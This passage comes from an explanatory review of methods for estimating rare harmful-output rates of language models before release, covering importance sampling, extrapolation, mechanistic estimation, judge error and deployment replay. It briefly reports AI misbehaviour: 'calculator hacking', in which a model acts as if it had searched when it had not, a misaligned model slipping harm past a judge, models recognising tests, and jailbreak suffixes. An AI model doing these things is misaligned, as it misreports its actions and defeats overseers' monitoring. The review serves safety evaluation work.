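Importance sampling did best but was still inaccurate. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate nearly 4 times too low or about 11 times too high. Results also varied a lot between distributions. On the four-layer model, the Markov chain method had a loss of 0.55 on one distribution and 2.30 on another.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the rare output, which can be infeasible. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for each value. They also hope to train models to have lower estimated probabilities of failure. With importance sampling, this is ordinary adversarial training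 on failures already found. Extrapolation might also reduce failures that nobody has found.

### Treating uncorrelated parts as independent

Quadratic logit decomposition collects the model's last activations before the logits for n ordinary inputs. It rescales them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then splits each activation into a part a along one direction and a remainder b. The direction points towards the nearest activation that would produce the target token.

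The method pairs every a with every b, including those from different inputs. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. Sorting the a values lets the program compute this share without checking every pair.

The saving depends on how much each part contributes. In an idealised case where a and b contribute equally to an event of probability p, the method needs about 1/√p inputs instead of 1/p. If a alone determines the output, the extra pairs add no information.

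The pairing gives the right answer if a and b are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose both parts are unusually large on the same 1% of inputs, with random and unrelated signs, so their correlation is zero. If the target requires both to be large and positive, the true probability is 0.01 × 1/4 = 0.0025. Each part is large and positive on 0.5% of inputs, so pairing them at random gives 0.005² = 0.000025, which is a hundred times too low. If the two parts were instead large on different inputs, their correlation would still be zero, but the true probability would be zero and the estimate too high.

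When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, it improved but levelled off below importance sampling's performance. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption. Repeating the calculation on fresh inputs would measure the estimate's variance but not this bias, so the method has no error bound that holds without the assumption. The version of importance sampling that samples each position separately is unbiased even with a poor proposal, although its weights can be very uneven. The Markov chain version also depends on the chain having run for long enough.

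### Scoring an estimate of zero

Comparing these methods requires a way to score estimates of tiny probabilities. Squared error works badly because it favors estimates near zero. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, the squared error is 10⁻¹⁸ for an estimate of zero and 81 times as large for an estimate of 10⁻⁸.

The ratio-based loss has the opposite problem, because it is infinite when the estimate is zero. A single zero among 256 target tokens therefore makes a method's average loss infinite. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton replaced every estimate x with axᶜ + b, which turns a zero into b. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss against the true probabilities, leaving out each token in turn when fitting to avoid overfitting. The losses in the table therefore include a correction that a tester with an unknown harm rate could not make, because the tester has no true probabilities to fit.

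In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, integrated from q to p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily it penalises underestimates. For each q, the loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting an event's actual probability minimises the expected loss.

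With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is Wu and Hilton's loss. The loss is then 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. With α = 1.5, it is about 3.0 for both.

The penalty for an estimate of zero is finite but depends strongly on ε. With α = 2 and ε = 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, one of the settings used, the penalty is about 3,000 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 30 million if it is 10⁻⁵, so a few zero estimates can still dominate an average. Parulekar and Liu report that the ranking of the methods stayed the same as they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

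### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also developed an estimator that applies splitting to activations instead of partial texts. The score of an activation is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is above zero when the target has the highest logit. The program raises a threshold in stages to zero. As in multilevel splitting of partial texts, it copies the activations that pass each threshold and multiplies the fractions that pass to get its estimate. The model can't continue the copies as it would unfinished texts, so a Markov chain moves them instead, rejecting any move that takes the score below the current threshold.

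Running the chain requires knowing how probable each activation is, but the model provides only examples. Parulekar and Liu therefore fit a distribution to these examples. They use a Student-t distribution for each rescaled coordinate because it makes extreme values more likely than a normal distribution does. In tuning tests, the loss was typically about five times as high with a normal distribution.

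Even with perfect sampling, the method estimates the probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the probability under the model's real activations. Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates, especially on strings of hexadecimal characters, to a poor fit in the tails. The fitted distribution also treats the coordinates as independent, so it replaces the independence assumption of quadratic logit decomposition with a different one. The sampler may find extreme activations that no text can produce.

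Which method scores better depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized. With squared error on a logarithmic scale, splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition on all three models. With α = 1.5, splitting beat every other method on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition beat splitting because quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

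The tendency to overestimate, which a safety tester might prefer, was observed in small models on one benchmark, and no theorem makes the estimates upper bounds. The true probabilities are also uncertain. At 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion reference samples contain about four hits on average, which gives a relative error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a certificate of safety.

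### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) uses a less safe variant without importance weights. Its method, Logit Path Extrapolation, combines Qwen 3 4B with a version modified to refuse less often. At each token, it takes a weighted average of the two models' logits, with weight τ on the original and 1 − τ on the variant, then samples from the result. Setting τ = 1 gives the original model.

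The harm rate falls as τ rises. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the rate fell roughly linearly with τ where the rate was below 50%. They therefore measure the rate at values of τ where harm is common, fit a line to its logarithm and extend the line to τ = 1.

A simple case shows why the line might be straight. Suppose the model makes one choice between complying and refusing, and every compliant reply is harmful. Averaging the logits makes the log-odds of complying an exactly linear function of τ, and for small rates the log-odds nearly equal the logarithm of the rate. Real completions involve many choices, so the relationship doesn't have to be linear.

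The program first draws 10 completions at each setting, starting from τ = 0.95 and moving towards the variant in steps of 0.05, until at least half are harmful. It then moves back towards the original model, drawing up to 100 completions at each setting, and stops at the first setting with no harmful ones. If fewer than two settings give a nonzero rate, it reports a default of 10⁻⁶. This happened for fewer than 1% of prompts.

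Pernice and Aranguri started with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and kept those for which the original model gave no harmful completions in 100 attempts. They then tested how well each method distinguished requests with at least one harmful completion in 100,000 from those with none. Logit Path Extrapolation did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer completions.

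The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen request from the harmful group gets a higher estimate than one from the other group. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so multiplying them all by 1,000 would not change it. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking prompts by risk, and a tester who needs an accurate harm rate may save less or nothing.

The method also beat importance sampling, but that baseline drew whole completions from the modified model. Angell and colleagues' proposal switches back to the original model after the first few tokens, which probably makes its weights much more even.

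If the true curve bends beyond the measured settings, the estimate can be wrong by a large factor. Suppose the harm rate is 32% at τ = 0.5 and 1% at τ = 0.7. A straight line through these points predicts 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the original model. If the true curve becomes twice as steep after τ = 0.7, the actual rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the estimate is about 180 times too high.

The curve could also flatten. Suppose the model has another mechanism for producing harmful completions, unrelated to its tendency to refuse, with a rate of 10⁻³ at every setting. This mechanism accounts for only a tenth of the harmful completions at τ = 0.7, so 100 samples would not reveal it. At τ = 1, it accounts for nearly all of them, and the extrapolated estimate is about 19 times too low.

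The stopping rule also introduces bias. With 100 completions per setting, the lowest nonzero rate the program can record is 1%. If the true rate at a setting is 0.3%, there is a 26% chance of seeing at least one harmful completion, and the program then records more than three times the true rate. Otherwise, it leaves the setting out of the fit. This tends to make the line too flat and the final estimate too high.

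Larger samples can reduce this bias and the random error of the fit, but they don't show that the line stays straight, so any bound from the method depends on that assumption. A tester could check the line by drawing completions at a setting close to τ = 1 and applying importance weights computed exactly from the two models' token probabilities. This check doesn't assume a straight line, but it can fail in the same ways as any other importance sampling.

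### Estimating from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to estimate a model's behaviour by analysing how its weights transform inputs into outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities takes about three million samples, whereas seeing the combined event would take about 10¹⁸.

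ARC calls such estimates mechanistic because they deduce the answer from the network's structure, though it has no formal definition of the term. Suppose a structural analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs. Plain sampling would estimate the average as 1. If the possible inputs are all strings of n bits, a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because the network's structure gives no reason to expect an output of 1 on the untested inputs.

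ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. For any network design, there should be an estimator that takes the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, which must be no longer than the network itself but needn't make sense to a person. In about the time needed for n runs of the network, the estimator should achieve a mean squared error no larger than that of n random samples. Because the explanation could just state the answer to a single question, ARC requires the estimator to answer a family of randomly chosen questions about the network.

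Matching the squared error of sampling is not enough for rare harm, because an estimator that always returns zero has a lower squared error than sampling whenever nH is below 1. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling in every case would do much better on highly structured cases, such as trained networks, but this is a further conjecture.

The main result so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons with normally distributed inputs. These are simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to every result. Their algorithm calculates summary statistics called cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before, without running the network. The first cumulants are the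 means, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure how far the activations are from a normal distribution.

For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and the average error over random weights. Experiments used the more common ReLU activation and a width of 256. With the same number of operations as sampling, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times lower for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for four. For eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The current software also often takes longer to run than sampling.

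Wu and colleagues also estimated the probability that a value in the final hidden layer exceeds a high threshold, using about as many operations as 5,695 plain samples require. For probabilities of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times lower than 1/5,695, their relative error was below 30%, while plain sampling would have a relative error of 1,000%.

The proof doesn't bound the error for any particular trained network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make specific higher cumulants important, while the algorithm keeps only the lowest ones. ARC hopes to update an explanation after each training step so that it identifies the cumulants that matter. ARC compares the random network to the base case of a proof by induction and these updates to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

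ARC has also developed mechanistic estimates for other random problems. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers intersections of random half-spaces, random logical formulas and permanents of random matrices. AIcrowd's *Problem setup* describes an open challenge to estimate the average values of a network's neurons from its structure. The score rewards accuracy and low compute use.

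### Doubts about mechanistic estimation

In *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, Matolcsi, who spent 15 months at ARC, calls Wu and Hilton's experiment a negative result for ARC's ideas because the method those ideas inspired did worse than importance sampling. Matolcsi adds that these were only first experiments and don't settle the matter. Wu and Hilton describe quadratic logit decomposition as an early proof of concept.

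A more basic objection is that it seems impossible to estimate the probability that ChatGPT will say a particular word after a hundred words of reasoning. Matolcsi used to reply that ARC needs to know such probabilities only as well as the model does, but could not explain what it means for a model to know them. A colleague responded that the disagreement concerns finer details of the argument, and took no position on whether the obstacles can be overcome. ARC recommends Matolcsi's longer critique to readers who want to understand the objections.

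In the example with three independent conditions, whether the conditions are in fact independent may depend on what users write, which the weights don't determine. This matters less for the harm rate of a single prompt, because the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens, whose probabilities are known. But a mechanistic estimator would still have to follow the effects of hundreds of random token choices through the network and then through the judge. No published method seems to do this, even for a small trained language model.

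## How does a rate for one prompt relate to a rate in deployment?

Most of the methods so far estimate the harm rate H(c) of a single prompt c. The deployment rate R is the average of these rates, weighted by each prompt's share D(c) of the traffic:

R = Σ D(c) H(c), summed over all prompts c

An accurate value of H(c) for one prompt fixes only one term of this sum. Suppose a tester knows that a prompt has a harm rate of exactly 10⁻³ and makes up one in ten million messages. That prompt contributes 10⁻¹⁰ to R. The other messages could contribute anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1, so the tester has learned practically nothing about R. The prompt's harm rate would be more useful if similar prompts had similar rates.

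### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues tested this by having another model, Grok-3, reword harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Grok-3 refused to reword four of the 313, which left 309 requests with 25 rewrites each. The rewrites were ordinary paraphrases, not attempts to trick the target model. The researchers estimated a harm rate for every version by importance sampling. The table shows their results for two requests about prejudice.

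| Request | Model | Original wording | Highest of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| First | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| First | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Second | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Second | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Second | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

For the first request to Phi-4, the two estimates differ by a factor of 300 million, but plain sampling can't practically check the lower one. Ten thousand harmless samples would show only that the rate was below 3 × 10⁻⁴, a fifth of the rewrite's estimated rate. The second request gives firmer evidence, because 0.19 is more than 600 times that bound.

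The highest of 25 noisy estimates also tends to be too high. To check for this, Angell and colleagues drew 100 plain samples for each of 100 requests, using the original wording and the rewrite with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the rewrite for Llama, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. The worst rewrites are therefore riskier than the originals, but some also change the request slightly. One, about a disputed card payment, leaves out the user's admission that they want to trick the shop.

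Suppose users send the second request to Phi-4 in all 26 wordings equally often. Even if only one wording ever led to harm, at a rate of 0.19, the average rate would be 0.19/26, or 0.7%, which is nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. More samples of the original wording would not reduce the error from using that estimate for all 26 wordings, because the error comes from differences between prompts.

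### The worst of many prompts

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst prompt in deployment will be. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose harm rate is at most τ. If n prompts arrive independently, the chance that all of them have rates of at most τ is F(τ) multiplied by itself n times, so

P(highest rate > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one prompt in 10,000 has a harm rate above 1%, a deployment that receives 10,000 prompts has a 63% chance of receiving at least one such prompt, and a deployment that receives 100,000 has a 99.995% chance.

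Angell and colleagues tested this formula on their 7,725 rewrites. They put a random 30% in an evaluation set, used the observed shares there as F, and predicted the highest rate among the other 70%. The predictions were close at several thresholds. But they did not group the rewrites by request before splitting them. Each request had 25 rewrites, so the chance that none of them landed in the evaluation set was 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500. Nearly every prompt in the other 70% was therefore a new wording of a request already in the evaluation set. A test on new requests would have to keep all the rewrites of a request on the same side of the split.

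The observed shares also can't describe prompts riskier than any in the evaluation set. If no evaluation prompt has a rate above τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1, and the formula gives a zero chance that any deployment prompt's rate will exceed τ, no matter how many prompts arrive.

### Extending the tail

To forecast beyond the evaluation set, Jones and colleagues extrapolate from its riskiest prompts. They convert each harm rate to a score,

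ψ = −ln(−ln H)

which rises with H and spreads out the small values. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, aψ + b, to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a. (Their paper prints the sign of b the wrong way round.)

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest rate by the same factor. If one prompt in 100 has a rate of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 10⁻⁴, that factor is 4/6, or 2/3. Applying it again gives a forecast of 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, for one prompt in 10,000, and applying it once more gives 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%, for one in 100,000.

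Extreme value theory gives the reason to expect a line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of draws above a score is approximately linear in that score far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with the scaling laws of model training that elicitation scores should belong to this family, but they don't prove it.

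Their main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. For each of four Claude models, the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a forecast that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. When the researchers used 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 90,000 others, their average error fell to 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 16. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

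These rates were probabilities of one specific harmful sentence, the stand-in described earlier. A smaller test used 100 to 500 sampled replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. This test was easier because 500 replies can't measure rates much below 0.2%, which limits the possible error to less than three orders of magnitude.

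*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses when such forecasts fail. The tail may curve beyond the range the evaluation set covers, or the evaluation set may lack a rare kind of prompt that deployment contains. In one experiment, 0.32% of prompts carried a suffix optimised to break the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually had none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one, so the forecast was too low.

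Schwarzer and Niekum found the same problem with real user prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low even though the deployment set was only eight times the size of the evaluation set.

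They propose training the model itself so that its tail follows the line. This can backfire, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In an early version of a game where the model had to protect a password, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks the parts of each update that would raise a prompt's risk score.

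Both papers mostly assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers may change their prompts in response to what the model does.

### False alarms and missed harms

All these rates depend on the judge. Let A be the rate of replies that are actually harmful. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful replies that it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless replies that it flags. The harm rate that testers measure is

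H = sA + f(1 − A)

Suppose A is 10⁻⁶, s is 0.9 and f is 10⁻⁴. The measured rate is 1.009 × 10⁻⁴, and it would be 1.000 × 10⁻⁴ if the model never produced anything harmful. Drawing more samples only estimates 1.009 × 10⁻⁴ more precisely. Importance sampling has the same problem, since its estimate is unbiased for the rate at which the judge labels outputs harmful, correctly or not. The estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 could be an accurate rate of actual harm only if the judge's false-alarm rate on that prompt were even lower.

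Solving the equation for A gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes:

A = (H − f)/(s − f)

Testers estimate s and f from replies that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small. For rare harm, it is unstable even with a good judge, because H and f are almost equal. With 100,000 replies that people have confirmed as harmless, the standard error of f is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 30 times A, so the corrected rate comes out negative nearly half the time. Estimating A to within 10% would take more than ten billion such replies.

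Having people re-read the replies the judge flags is much easier. In this example, the judge flags about 1,009 of ten million replies, and 9 of those are harmful. A person who reads the 1,009 removes the false alarms without having to know f, which gives an estimate of sA with a relative error of about 33%. The reader also has to be accurate, because mistaking one in a hundred of the false alarms for real harm would add ten cases to the nine.

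Missed harms are harder to find because they are scattered among the unflagged replies, which nobody re-reads. In the example, one unflagged reply in ten million is harmful. If a person reads 3,000 random unflagged replies and finds no harmful ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the harmful share of unflagged replies, which is a thousand times the actual rate A.

Testers can instead measure sensitivity on harmful replies from another source, such as a less safe variant of the model. But this assumes that the judge misses the same share of harmful replies from that source as from the target model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one calibration for several models relies on a similar assumption. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful replies that the judge misses, and examples from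 a weaker model would not reveal this.

The mix of users determines how much false alarms matter. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) considers a population in which a fraction η of users try to get around the safeguards. Suppose 5% of their attempts succeed, and the judge flags every success and one in 10,000 harmless replies. Then about five in six flagged replies are harmful if η is 1%, but only about one in 200 if η is 10⁻⁵.

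Wang and colleagues also find that such leakage causes most of the error when attackers are rare. They correct for it by multiplying the flagged rate by the ratio of the judge's precision to its recall. This ratio equals the actual rate divided by the flagged rate, so a labelled sample representative enough to measure the ratio could also have given the actual rate directly. They report an average error of 2.6% when η is at least 0.001, but their reference rates were uncertain by about 28%.

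### Replaying real conversations

Standard test suites aren't random samples from D, because their writers usually choose difficult prompts. The largest suite reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) has 2,100 prompts. If none of them produces a harmful output, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.14%, but this bound would apply to deployment only if the prompts were a random sample of what users send.

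The method in OpenAI's system card is more direct. A new model regenerates the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this method forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled the conversations at random and had a GPT-5 model label one new reply for each, so the share of flagged replies directly estimates R for that traffic.

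The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The table compares forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates measured after release, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
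| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and measured rates was 0.91. Much of this correlation arises because some categories are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In those cases it predicted the direction of change 84% of the time, and for GPT-5.4 its forecast was closer to the measured rate than the previous rate was in 8 of 11 categories.

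The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

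Deployment rates also varied over time, often more within one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt and other settings. Comparing simulated and real rates can't reveal the judge's mistakes, because the same judge labelled both sets of replies. If it wrongly flagged 2 in every 100,000 replies in each set, both rates would be too high by that amount.

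Real conversations largely avoid the problem of models recognising tests. A GPT-5.2 detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

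Replay is still plain sampling, so it can't measure very low rates. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. Their data left out business accounts, programming interfaces and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not apply to those uses.

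### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, later prompts depend on the model's earlier replies. A user whose request is refused may rephrase it, and the paraphrase experiment suggests this could raise the harm rate considerably. Replay keeps the earlier turns that an older model produced, so it can't show how users would respond to the new one. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns but saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

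Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to conversations by using another model to play the user. The simulated user behaves the same way under the target and the proposal, so its probabilities cancel, and the importance weight is the product of the weights of the model's replies. As with a single long reply, this weight can vary widely between samples, because changing the first 20 tokens of each of ten replies makes it depend on 200 tokens. The resulting rate is for simulated users, who may behave differently from real ones.

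In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) save the state of a conversation at important points and continue it from there in different ways. This resembles splitting and finds failures more efficiently than running whole conversations. But they deliberately seek out unusual paths, so the share of branches that fail doesn't estimate the failure rate unless the branches are weighted correctly. Anthropic also searches for harmful behaviour in simulated agent deployments, but presents the results as case studies, which can show that a behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur.

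Agents that use tools are especially hard to replay, because an unreleased model could damage live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The imitator could use the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A GPT-5.4 model then tried to tell the real final turn from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated turn for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

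When they replayed the tasks with the model that had originally done them, the rates of misaligned behaviour were also similar to the real rates. This is good evidence about typical runs, but rare failures may depend on rare events in the tools. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulator that produced too few of them could make an agent look safer than it is.
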